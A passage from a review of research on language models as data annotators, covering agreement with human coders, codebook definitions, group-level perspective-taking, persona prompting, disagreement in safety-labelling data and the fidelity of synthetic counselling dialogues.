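The study partly addresses these objections. For three further datasets, Nakamura and colleagues used other researchers' codebooks and compared the models with those researchers' own coders. On nostalgia in party politics, the original coders had an average alpha of 0.56 with each other. GPT-5.5 reached 0.54 with them, and Gemma 3 27B, a downloadable model from Google, reached 0.57. On a task with three categories, the original coders reached 0.45 with each other, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both reached about 0.44 with them. Weaker models sometimes agreed less with the coders.

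### Three readings of a mismatch

When a model and a person give different labels, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text and the codebook may allow both answers.

Labels from additional coders help to tell these possibilities apart. The published counts allow a rough estimate for the seven more reliable tasks, where the three students were unanimous on 565 texts and split two to one on 135. Setting aside each student in turn gives 2,100 comparisons:

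- In 270 comparisons the other two students disagreed. If models match the third student 66% of the time, a typical model differs in about 90 of these.
- In 1,830 comparisons the other two agreed. At 89%, a typical model differs in about 200 of these.

About two-thirds of the mismatches are on texts that the study classes as clear, because clear texts are much more common. However, in 135 of those 1,830 comparisons, the other two students had outvoted the one set aside, so a model that sided with the majority would count as a mismatch. Even if models always sided with the majority, about 65 mismatches would remain in which a model contradicted three people who all agreed. That is over a fifth of the total. The estimate is crude because it uses averages over tasks and includes the weak Mistral 7B, but it suggests that ambiguity doesn't explain all of the models' disagreements with people.

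A person who is outvoted may still be right, so someone has to reread the text against the codebook to find out who is wrong. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, did this for samples of Mistral 7B's output. In 50 reports about protests in the United States, they judged the model correct in 48% of cases and the human gold label wrong in 10%. About one in five of the model's apparent errors was therefore an error in the gold label. In 24 reports of political violence in Pakistan, they judged the gold label to be at fault in only 4% of cases and the model's reasoning in 50%.

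Sometimes a single sentence in the codebook clearly shows that the model's label is wrong. Mistral 7B, for example, labelled a manifesto's promise of more money for education as support for welfare, although the codebook excludes education from the welfare category.

The codebook doesn't settle the ambiguous cases. One text that divided people in the Nakamura study was a minister's reply in the British parliament, thanking a colleague for her effective campaign. It is unclear whether a conventional courtesy like this counts as "emotive rhetoric". In another, the Maldives describes climate change as a threat to its people's survival without mentioning security. More careful reading won't resolve such cases, because the researcher has to decide what the concept covers. If people agree once the rule is changed, their disagreement came from the old rule.

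Running one model repeatedly is a less dependable way to find ambiguous texts. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven models ten times each with some randomness. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts people disagreed about and on 11% of the others. Gemma 3 27B almost never changed its label on either group, so repeated runs revealed little about which texts people would label differently.

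### When a codebook redefines a common word

Halterman and Keith are mainly concerned with concepts that researchers define for their own purposes. Political scientists don't agree on what a protest is, for example. One well-known American dataset counts rallies in support of a person or a cause, while another classification scheme explicitly excludes them. BFRS, the Pakistani violence dataset, generally reserves "riot" for clashes in which neither side is a state force, so it usually labels a crowd fighting the police a "violent political demonstration", though many newspaper readers would call both riots.

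Halterman and Keith gave small open models the full codebooks for three datasets and no training examples. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses texts that belong in a category or includes texts that don't. The best scores were 0.57 on violence in Pakistan, 0.65 on American protests and 0.21 on party manifestos, which had 142 categories. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 0.51 on the protests.

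Halterman and Keith then tested whether the models were using the definitions. In one test, they shuffled the category names, so that the definition of a riot might appear under the name of another kind of event. A model that followed the definitions would have done about as well as before, but both models they tested did worse. In another test, they added a note that a category did not apply to any text mentioning elephants, and inserted a remark about elephants into some of the texts. The models also did badly on this test. In one comparison, Mistral 7B improved when they deleted the definitions and left only the category names.

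The models kept applying a workable everyday concept of a riot even though the codebook defined the term differently, which is almost the opposite of lacking intuition.

Further training and better models can both fix the problem, at least partly. Training Mistral 7B on about 21,000 labelled examples raised its score on the Pakistani data from 0.53 to 0.82. When Nakamura and colleagues tried 100 texts from the same dataset, with all 12 categories, GPT-5.5 reached an alpha of 0.64 with the original labels and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.67, while the three PhD students averaged 0.46. Halterman and Keith had published the labelled data in 2024, before either model came out, so the models may have seen some of the labels. Even so, the best models of 2026 may not have the weakness that Halterman and Keith found in small models of 2024.

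A better model doesn't help if the researcher never defines the concept. Human annotators ask what a vague instruction means, as Halterman and Keith point out in *What is a protest anyway?* (2026), but a model can apply an undefined term without flagging it. The researcher then gets a full set of labels with no warning that the concept was never defined.

### Hate speech in Bangla

Cultural knowledge is harder to put in a codebook. For *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) collected 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube. Three graduate students labelled each comment as offensive, sexual harassment, violence, harmful, propaganda or not hateful, and the majority vote set the final label. The 17 models tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to OpenAI's o1, rarely scored above 0.47 in F1.

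One comment reads "Let Papon be beaten with shoes and thrown out of the BCB" (Bangladesh's cricket board). The students labelled it as violence, but the label depends on knowledge that the comment doesn't contain. Someone who knows that hitting a person with a shoe is a common way to humiliate them in South Asia might call it offensive instead, and someone who follows Bangladeshi cricket might read it as ordinary anger from a fan.

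Some models were also unstable. Hasan and colleagues told each model that it was an annotator with a particular identity, then repeated the task with the opposite identity. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 31% of its labels between "journalist" and "not journalist", while Qwen 2.5 7B changed fewer than 1% between "female" and "not female". Mistral 7B was stable but inaccurate. It changed fewer than 5% of its labels for any identity and had an F1 of about 0.24. The models' stated reasons were also a poor guide to accuracy, because they often closely resembled the human annotators' reasons even when the label was wrong.

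Hasan and colleagues deliberately chose overlapping categories, and scores improved most when they removed "offensive", so the label set caused part of the failure. They rated no model "human-like", but one of their requirements was an F1 and a kappa of at least 0.85, which many human teams would miss. Some figures in the paper's text don't match its tables, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single number. The study is good evidence that model annotation of Bangla was unreliable at the time, but all the models date from early 2025 or before, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

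### Praise and blame in TED talks

In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) chose a task that people also find difficult. Annotators decided whether sentences from TED talks expressed an evaluation, then sorted the evaluations into Affect (the speaker's feelings), Judgement (of people's behaviour) and Appreciation (of things). Twenty-four linguistics students practised for a semester. An experienced linguist labelled 440 sentences to serve as the gold standard.

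| Average alpha | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Students and the linguist | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 30B and the linguist | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and the linguist | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral Large and the linguist | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The models' labels were closer to the linguist's than the students' were in all three categories. The comparison slightly favors the models, though. The students' figures measure agreement among three people, the two students and the linguist, so they also reflect the students' disagreements with each other. Imamovic and colleagues also gave the models whichever of three candidate prompts best reproduced the linguist's labels. Neither the models nor the students did well, and Imamovic and colleagues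 consider neither set of labels reliable enough to train a classifier.

For example, one student labelled "I think it's been a weird 100 years" as Appreciation, since a century is a thing, and another labelled it as Judgement, presumably because "weird" is a word for people. Sentences that evaluate someone without an evaluative word also caused trouble. The guidelines didn't specify whether to label what a sentence states or what it implies, so two students could both follow them and still disagree. The models labelled many cases of Judgement as Affect, and found only 16% to 22% of the sentences that the linguist had marked as Judgement.

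### Telling missing knowledge from missing rules

In all of these difficult tasks, the right label depends on something beyond the ordinary meaning of the words. It may be a special definition, a fact about Bangladeshi public life or a convention about implied praise. If nobody has written down the convention, people and models both struggle, as they did on the TED talks. If a model lacks human intuition, people should agree with each other but not with the model.

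An older study contains a clear example. Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, compared people with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on ten tasks about computer code. Four of them show how differently the results can turn out:

| Task (mean alpha) | People with people | People with models | Models with models |
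|---|---|---|---|
| Do two functions have the same goal? | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Has a code change fixed a reported problem? | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Does a sentence express cause and effect? | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Is a summary of the code concise? | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.74 |

On the second task, two people agreed at 0.80, so the cases can't have been very ambiguous, yet the models hardly agreed with the people or with each other. All three models are now obsolete, and a current model might do this task easily. But the comparison is still useful for diagnosis, because low agreement between people and models means little unless we know how well the people agreed with each other.

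### Agreement and shared mistakes

The last row of that table is a reason to doubt that agreement among models is a sign of quality. The models largely agreed about which summaries were concise, but people did not agree with the models or with each other. Ahmed and colleagues found that agreement among models usually goes along with agreement between models and people, and they suggest using agreement among models to decide whether a task suits them. They also warn that replacing more than one human per item with models can inflate the agreement figures, because models agree with each other so much.

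A model can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still mislabel every post from one group. Suppose 1,000 posts each have a correct yes-or-no label, and 100 of them are in a regional dialect. Two people each mislabel a random 10% of the posts. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A model labels all 900 standard posts correctly and all 100 dialect posts incorrectly. It agrees with each person on about 810 standard posts that the person labels correctly and about 10 dialect posts that the person also mislabels. That is also 82%, but the model's labels are useless for studying dialect speakers.

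Nakamura and colleagues' second test would probably detect a model this bad, because its mismatches would not be concentrated on the texts people disagree on. A less flawed model could pass, since most mismatches in their own data fall on clear texts. Their results support a narrower claim about tasks with a clear written codebook and yes-or-no labels. If a researcher would accept a PhD student who had just read the instructions as an additional coder on such a task, a good recent model should agree with the other coders about as well as the student would. Deciding formally whether a model may replace an annotator requires a statistical test designed for that purpose.

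Mistakes that people and models share are harder to detect. In one South Indian village assembly, a speaker complains that the council approved "OAP" (presumably old-age pension) for 13 people but only two have received it. Someone who had worked in such a village might know at once whether this counts as a dispute about allocating funds. Three students at Harvard have to guess, and the models have learned from text mostly written far from that village. If they all guess the same way, they agree perfectly, but the label may still be wrong. The expert check covered climate security and World Bank fiscal policy, so it can't rule out shared mistakes in the village assembly labels.

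Different models also learn from much of the same text, so the labels from 13 models are not independent. Nakamura and colleagues recommend sending the texts that models label differently to human reviewers. Reviewers who see only those texts will never see the ones that every model gets wrong in the same way. The procedure begins with people labelling a small random sample, which can expose a shared mistake, provided that those people have knowledge the models lack.

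## Disagreement among people and the opinions of groups

When annotators give their own views, they can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. If six of ten readers find a joke about a politician's weight toxic, a dataset that keeps only the majority label gives the joke the same label as a threat that all ten found toxic.

### What a majority vote throws away

In their survey *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) attribute some disagreement to ambiguous texts, vague guidelines and overly fine rating scales, and some to annotators, who differ in their values and experience and get tired. They cite research in which moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture did, and a study in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academics. They also cite a finding that annotators give inconsistent answers about 25%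 of the time.

Keeping every label keeps a lot of noise along with the opinions, and a majority vote removes both. Majority voting works well when each item has one right label and the mistakes are random. But if only two of ten annotators belong to the group that a slur targets, and only those two recognise it, the vote will always discard their interpretation.

Knowing who the annotators were does not recover the lost interpretations. Xu and Jurgens report that on less socially charged tasks, such as judging how similar two words are, demographic attributes do not consistently explain who gives which label. They also warn against predicting one person's labels from those of a group.

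### The average and the spread

A researcher may want to know a group's average judgement or the full spread of judgements within it. On a yes-or-no question, the average also gives the spread, because if 60% say yes then 40% say no. On a rating scale, groups with the same average can have different spreads. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of an angry Reddit comment about men who make laws on women's bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was on a five-point scale. Two men chose the second-lowest point and two the middle. Two women chose the lowest point, one the middle and one the highest. With the scale running from 0 to 1, both groups average 0.375, but the women disagree much more than the men.

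Language models are considerably better at predicting the average of people's ratings than at predicting how much those ratings vary. The average may be all a website needs to decide which comments to hide, but someone studying which comments divide people also needs to know the variation.

### A group's opinion as a quantity to estimate

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, study perspective-taking, in which an annotator estimates how a group would judge an item instead of giving a personal view. They point out that neither a person nor a model can observe the group's average judgement directly. Both have to estimate it, so a fair comparison depends on whose estimates are closer.

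They write a single estimate as the true value plus three errors:

estimate = true value + representation bias + processing bias + noise

Representation bias comes from a wrong picture of who is in the group, while processing bias comes from errors in turning that picture into a number. In one example, an older annotator is asked to judge how members of Generation Z would take the slang word "slay". The annotator may think only of the few young people they know, and may then interpret the word as violent, as they normally would.

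When both biases point the same way, they add more error together than separately. If each is 0.1, the total is 0.2 and its square is 0.04, twice the sum of the separate squares. Amin and colleagues expect this to be common when people judge a group they don't belong to, because the same social background causes both biases. A model's two biases may come from different stages of its training, which would make them less likely to point the same way, and they could partly cancel.

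Researchers can also average several estimates. If each one has total bias μ and variance V, and the errors of any two have correlation γ, the expected squared error of an average of k estimates is

error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

The variance part comes from summing k variances and k(k − 1) covariances of size γV, then dividing by k². Only the last term shrinks as k grows, so adding more estimates removes neither the bias they all share nor the correlated part of the variance.

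Suppose that 60% of a group finds a comment toxic. A random member labels the comment 1 if she finds it toxic and 0 if she doesn't. Her label is an unbiased estimate of the group's share because she is drawn at random, and its expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Suppose also that a model estimates the share directly, with a bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01.

| Source of the estimate | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
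|---|---|---|---|
| One group member | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Five group members, averaged | 0 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Six group members, averaged | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| One model estimate | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Unlimited model estimates with uncorrelated errors | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

One model estimate is about as accurate as a sample of five people (0.24 / 0.05 = 4.8). Averaging repeated runs of the model cannot make it more accurate than a sample of six, because the bias of 0.2 remains.

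The number of people a model is equivalent to depends on how divided the group is. If 95% of the group finds the comment toxic, one member's label has an error of only 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and the same model is equivalent to slightly less than one person. The calculation also assumes that the people are a random sample of the group. Crowd workers who sign up for a labelling task may not be, in which case their average is also biased.

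### Estimates of what people find toxic

Amin and colleagues tested these ideas on 120 online comments. About 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people gave their own rating of each comment. The share of each group who called a comment toxic served as the true value. Other people and various models then estimated those shares.

A single estimate from a GPT model had a lower error than a single human estimate for all three groups. The model estimates had less bias and much less variance. People tended to underestimate how many members of the group would find a comment toxic. For women's judgements, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five people's own labels, which is close to the worked example.

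People were also worse at estimating what groups other than their own would say, especially when women estimated men's answers, while the model's errors were more even across groups. This fits the idea that people's two biases reinforce each other, but the experiment doesn't measure the biases separately, so other explanations remain possible.

Only some models did better than people, depending on the model's family and size. Running one model repeatedly helped only a little, as the formula predicts when variance is already small. Mixing models from different families reduced the error modestly, but the best single model often still beat the mixture.

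### Where people keep an advantage

Amin and colleagues tested 16 models on increasingly narrow groups using DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations with a chatbot. For each conversation, 123 people with known demographics had judged whether the chatbot's reply was safe. All 16 models made larger errors as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black or Latina women. Errors were also generally larger for less common groups, such as Black raters, than for more common ones, such as White raters.

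Some of that rise may come from small samples, since a narrow group has few raters and its measured average is uncertain. But sample size can't fully explain the rise, because several models became more accurate as the group narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men without a college education. Amin and colleagues suggest that the training data represent those men well. DICES has no data on how well people predict other groups' ratings, so it shows where models get worse but not whether people would do better.

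On the toxicity data, a model could score well by learning roughly how toxic each comment seems to everybody, without knowing anything about a particular group. Amin and colleagues therefore made a more direct comparison, correlating the difference between two groups' true shares on each comment with the difference an annotator had estimated. An annotator who gives the same answer for every group would score about zero.

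For differences between women and men, people estimating their own group's judgements reached a correlation of 0.27 and the best model reached 0.34, a gap that could be due to chance. For differences between men and non-binary people, the human estimates reached 0.31, while several strong models, including GPT-5.1 with high reasoning, stayed below 0.08. Only GPT-5.1 with less reasoning came close to the human estimates. So models can estimate the general level of disapproval well and still miss which comments bother one group more than another. The human estimates were also weak, since a correlation of 0.31 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

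The reference values for non-binary people are also imprecise. If the true share is 60%, the share measured from 15 raters has a variance of 0.24 / 15 = 0.016, compared with about 0.004 for the women's figures.

### When reasoning makes the estimate worse

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but Amin and colleagues found that this doesn't reliably improve perspective-taking and can make it much worse. In one case, the task was to estimate what share of non-binary people would find a comment containing "MEN ARE TRASH" toxic. Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and answered 42%, but the true share was 89%.

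Amin and colleagues use the term "criterion drift" for when the model stops estimating what people would say and applies a definition of toxicity instead. In the traces they read, this drift lowered the estimates. That helped Qwen3 8B, which had averaged 79% without reasoning when the true average was 63%, but hurt Qwen3 32B, which had averaged 61% and was already slightly low.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, found something similar on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. They asked models to predict what share of annotators would give a label, and compared DeepSeek reasoning models, trained on problems with checkable answers, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. The reasoning models came closer to the true share in 62% of the comparisons on randomly chosen items,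 but in only 18% on items where at least a third of the annotators were in the minority.

Ni and colleagues found that asking the ordinary models to think step by step usually improved their estimates of the share, so step-by-step thinking isn't harmful in itself. The reasoning models' training may matter more. In 40 items they examined on which the two kinds of model differed, the reasoning model's answers usually relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, whereas the ordinary model's answers took account of annotators' different backgrounds. The reasoning model's assumption is the right one when the goal is to apply a rule.

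None of these models did well on the most divided items. Always answering "50%" would have missed the true share on those items by at most 17 percentage points, while the models missed by 19 to 29 points, averaged over model sizes. The models had no information that the researchers had picked those items for being divisive, but they often gave lopsided answers to questions on which people were nearly evenly split.

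The wording of the request made a large difference. Ni and colleagues estimated the proportion of annotators who would say yes either by asking a model for it directly or by asking the model ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. The direct question gave the better estimate in more than 90% of comparisons, but counting repeated answers was better for finding the majority label.

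### The spread of emotions

In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reproduce the whole spread of people's labels. They used 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions. Three to five people had labelled each comment, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". The researchers then collected 40 answers per comment from each of four models.

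They measured two things. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the people's distribution of labels with the model's, and is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they have no label in common. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy of a comment's labels is 0 when everyone picks the same emotion, 1 when two emotions share the labels equally, and 2 when four do. If a model were uncertain about the same comments as people, its entropy would rise and fall with theirs.

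| Model | Divergence from people | Correlation with people's entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| RoBERTa, trained on GoEmotions | 0.30 | 0.47 |

RoBERTa is a small, older language model, but it came much closer to people than the others because it was trained on human labels for this task. Its score may be inflated, since its training comments came from the same corpus as the test and may have included some of the test items. But Ni and colleagues also found that small models trained on thousands of human-labelled items beat the best large model on eight of ten test sets.

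The emotion study's title slightly overstates how accurate the models' labels are. Even on comments where all the annotators agreed, the four general models diverged from them by 0.31 to 0.56, so part of the gap is ordinary mislabelling. Three of the four used "disapproval" far too often. The method also puts the models at a disadvantage. The prompt asked which emotions a comment expressed, rather than how readers would disagree about it, and counting repeated answers is the weaker way to get a distribution. Three to five annotators also give only a rough idea of how divided a larger group would be.

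The results for individual emotions are more informative than the overall scores. The models matched people's labels well for gratitude, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.76, but hardly at all for approval, at 0.10 to 0.15. People usually express gratitude with a word like "thanks", whereas approval often depends on what the writer is responding to. Inoshita and colleagues scored each emotion on how explicitly its vocabulary signals it, and this score correlated at 0.51 with how well the models matched people's labels.

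A low average error can also be misleading. On a second dataset, where people gave numerical ratings of how pleasant or exciting a sentence is, Qwen3-8B had the smallest error because it kept its ratings close to the middle. GPT-5.4-mini made larger errors but was better at identifying which sentences people rated high or low.

Calibration closes part of the gap. The best method Inoshita and colleagues tried learns a curve for each emotion that converts the model's rate into the human rate. It reduced the divergence by 12% to 14% for three models but slightly increased it for Qwen3-8B. No calibrated model came near RoBERTa's 0.30. Calibration also needs human labels, though fewer than a full dataset would.

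### How many people a panel of models is worth

A researcher could ask many different models, rather than one model many times, and treat their votes as a sample of opinion. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tried this with 32 models on three tasks about what follows from a sentence or best explains a situation. They compared the models' votes with existing labels from 100 people per item and calculated how many randomly drawn human labels per item would have produced the same error.

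The 32 models were equivalent to 2.3 people on one task, 3.75 on another and 3.4 on the third. Li and colleagues estimate that adding more models of the same kind would raise these figures to at most about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. On a separate set of 1,000 comments labelled for toxicity, 32 models were equivalent to only 1.5 people.

The correlated term in the error formula explains why. If the models' errors were unrelated, averaging 32 models would leave about 3% of the error variance, but 34% to 44% remained. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports the same problem for a panel of nine models judged against a single correct label. The panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

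Li and colleagues improved panels of models by adding members that made different mistakes. They started from the five or seven most accurate models, which gave largely the same answers, and replaced at most two of them. The new panels were slightly more accurate and closer to the human distribution, even though the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd on their own.

Li and colleagues found that 32 models were worth 1.5 people on toxic comments, but Amin and colleagues found one model worth three to five. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the comments, models and error measures differ. The instructions differed too. Li and colleagues collected each model's own label, while Amin and colleagues asked a model what percentage of a group would call the comment toxic. Together with Ni and colleagues' finding about direct questions, this suggests that a model's own labels are a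 poor guide to what it can predict about how people disagree. Researchers who want those predictions should ask for them directly.

### Answering as someone else

Another method is persona prompting, in which the researcher describes a person, such as a Black woman, and tells the model to answer as that person would. Occhipinti and colleagues tried this with 23 openly downloadable models, which rated tweets for intimacy, Reddit comments for offensiveness and work emails for politeness. They compared each model's probabilities for the five possible answers with ratings from 971 people.

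Without a persona, the models' answers were generally closest to those of White and college-educated annotators, so leaving demographics out of the prompt doesn't produce a neutral annotator.

Adding a persona to the chat versions of the models made hardly any difference on average, because gains for some groups offset losses for others. It brought the models slightly closer to White annotators and men, and moved them away from Black annotators and women. The largest losses were on offensiveness, where a Black persona increased the distance from Black annotators' ratings by about as much as moving 30% of the probability one step along the scale.

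Occhipinti and colleagues also compared each persona's effect with the real difference between that group and the average annotator, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Group and task | Real difference from the average | Change caused by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian annotators, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |
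| Black annotators, politeness | +0.028 | +0.003 |

The models exaggerated a real difference for Black annotators, predicted one for women that did not exist, and got the direction wrong for Asian annotators. This looks more like a stereotype of who takes offence than knowledge of the groups. Each text also had only about six ratings in total, so a group's "distribution" for one text may rest on one or two people. Occhipinti and colleagues controlled for this and found that their main comparisons still held.

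Chatbot training may cause the uneven effect. In the base versions of the same models, which had learned only to continue text, a persona helped every group on average. In a related result, Amin and colleagues found that chatbot training made one Gemma model's estimates more consistent but less accurate on average, reducing their variance about 33-fold while raising their bias from about 0.01 to 0.10.

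Asking for a percentage avoids some of this, because the model describes the group instead of acting as a member of it, which Amin and colleagues consider an easier task. The weakness on smaller groups remains, and it appears in both studies.

### Conflicting labels in safety data

Developers use labelled examples of safe and unsafe text to train and test chatbots and to filter their output. Models now supply many of these labels, and they disagree with one another. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five models label chatbot replies from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. The replies were about drugs, weapons and banned substances. Any two models, even two from the same company, gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the replies. The models were from the GPT-4o and Qwen families, so current ones may disagree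 less.

Disagreement among annotators can have different causes, which a majority vote does not distinguish. Oesterling and colleagues divide these causes by what a developer should do about them. If annotators misunderstand the task, the developer should improve the instructions. If the policy is ambiguous, the developer should clarify its wording. If people hold different values, the developer has to decide whose judgement counts.

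To tell them apart, Oesterling and colleagues fitted a small set of readable rules to each annotator's labels. A rule might be that the annotator marks a reply unsafe when the user brings up a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject. They then compared the DICES raters' rules with rules fitted to experts' labels.

Some raters misunderstood the instructions, which asked only about the chatbot's reply, and marked conversations unsafe because the user said something harmful. Others objected when the chatbot deflected a harmful remark instead of refusing or correcting it, and the policy didn't specify whether deflection was enough. Demographic groups also differed. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and asked about Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.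 Most demographic groups had rules that picked out replies they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Training a chatbot on the majority labels would leave out these objections.

Written policies for models have the same gaps. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports that three leading models reached only moderate agreement when they judged whether answers complied with a developer's published rules. The models interpreted the wording and principles differently. A developer who switches from one model annotator to another may therefore change the policy in practice without editing its text.

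Combining labels is still useful when the aim is to enforce one policy. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes human labels for borderline requests that a strong safety filter had got wrong. The annotators agreed only moderately (kappa 0.55), and most disagreements were by one point on a four-point scale. Even so, a classifier trained on the combined human labels did better than one trained on the dataset's original labels.

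The loss is more serious in preference data, where annotators choose the better of two chatbot answers and developers train a model to produce answers like the winner. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, criticise these datasets for routinely reducing several people's choices to one. An answer that wins by 51 to 49 is then recorded the same way as one that wins by 99 to 1. They want dataset makers to preserve the variation, and consider doing so valuable even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

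Disagreement among models can't supply that variation. When GPT-4o labels a reply safe and Qwen labels it unsafe, there may be no group of people who hold either view. The conflict can still alert a developer to an unclear rule, but a developer who uses only one model doesn't get that warning. If that model labels every deflecting reply "safe", nothing in the data suggests that the raters in DICES were divided about deflection.

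## Synthetic dialogues compared with human conversations

A synthetic dialogue can have plausible messages and a plausible ending without developing as a human one would. In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the term process fidelity for the requirement that a dialogue develop turn by turn as human dialogues do. They tested for it in counselling dialogues. Real sessions are private and transcripts are costly to prepare, so developers use synthetic dialogues to train support chatbots and to simulate patients for trainee counsellors.

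### Who writes which side

The simplest method is to have one model write both sides of the dialogue. CACTUS uses this method to build a dataset of sessions in cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps clients notice distorted thoughts and replace them with more realistic ones. Before GPT-4o writes the dialogue, another model chooses the techniques and writes a plan that leads to a particular replacement thought, so the client's final insight is decided in advance. CACTUS uses this method rather than a conversation between two models because human evaluators found the scripted sessions more natural. GPT-5 wrote PsychEval's sessions from a prompt that requires each one to include at least one moment of mild resistance and one or two changes of topic, and to end with the counsellor giving a summary and homework.

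Two models can also talk to each other. In SimPsyDial, one copy of GPT-4 plays a client described in a real online request for help, and another plays the counsellor. Neither copy has access to the other's next line in advance, which makes the exchange closer to a real one. But the counsellor's instructions prescribe three stages, and the session ends after 50 turns or when the counsellor uses a phrase from a list of farewells. It is hard to generate these dialogues without such rules. When Gong and colleagues paired models, the conversations often continued to the turn limit, and the model playing the patient sometimes began to act as the counsellor.

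A third method keeps the human-written messages from one side of the conversation. PsyDial takes real text-based counselling sessions in Chinese, removes every client message, and has GPT-4o fill the gaps using a different person's problem. This protects the clients and keeps the timing and choices of professional counsellors. However, GPT-4o was given the counsellor's later replies when filling each gap, so the generated client messages can lead up to a question the counsellor hasn't asked yet.

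Longer pipelines divide the writing into steps. In *EMSDialog*, Ge, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) turned ambulance reports into conversations among crew, patients and bystanders. A program extracts the medical facts, one model plans the order of topics, a second writes the dialogue and a third makes it sound natural. Automatic checks send back any plan or draft that omits a fact, invents one, or changes topic in an order that emergency guidelines don't allow. The third model is needed because early drafts tended to state things that people would show, such as a medic declaring a patient "oriented to place" instead of asking where they were. The dialogues helped train software that predicts diagnoses, but the checks also exclude conversations in which the crew takes topics in the wrong order, as real crews under pressure presumably sometimes do.

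### Ten counselling datasets

Gong and colleagues compared ten datasets. Their human reference was ESConv, a set of 1,300 English text chats between people with a personal problem and crowd workers trained to give peer support. They generated three of the synthetic datasets with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and analysed one of these, Baseline, in two parts.

A model, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave each message one of 38 emotion labels, which a fixed table converted into a distress score from 0 to 1. Gong and colleagues counted a client as recovered at any turn with a score of 0.33 or less, which covers states such as hope and gratitude but not neutral ones. They then measured three aspects of recovery:

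- Onset is how far through the conversation the first recovered turn comes. In ESConv it averaged 0.56, just past the middle.
- The last-mile share is the part of the total improvement that happens in the final fifth of the conversation. In ESConv it was about half.
- Persistence is the share of turns after onset that stay recovered, which was also about half.

Many synthetic datasets had plausible endings. In ESConv, 95% of clients began in a negative state and 67% ended in a positive one. In CACTUS, SimPsyDial and PsyChain, between 78% and 88% ended in a positive state. But in the Dual Agent set, which Gong and colleagues generated by having two models talk to each other, 44% of clients never changed between negative, neutral and positive.

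The course of distress before those endings also varied less in the synthetic dialogues than in human conversations. Gong and colleagues sorted the distress curves into five typical shapes. The human conversations in ESConv were spread over all five, with at most 30% in any one. In PsyChain, 57% of clients followed the same slow decline from high distress, and in the two-model part of Baseline, 93% stayed distressed. Generating more conversations with such a method would add hardly any new kinds of recovery, even if the wording differed.

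Synthetic counsellors also relied on fewer strategies. In ESConv, no strategy made up more than 24% of the supporters' turns. In PsychEval, questions and suggestions made up 94%, and in the Dual Agent set, reassurance and suggestions made up 86%. The most frequent strategies largely followed the prompts, since the counsellors in the Dual Agent set had instructions to validate the patient's feelings.

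Synthetic counsellors almost never talked about their own experiences, while ESConv supporters did so in 12% of their turns. This difference is probably not a fault of the models. The real professionals in PsyDial talked about their own experiences in only 1% of their turns, because professional norms discourage it.

### How much a counsellor's turn predicts

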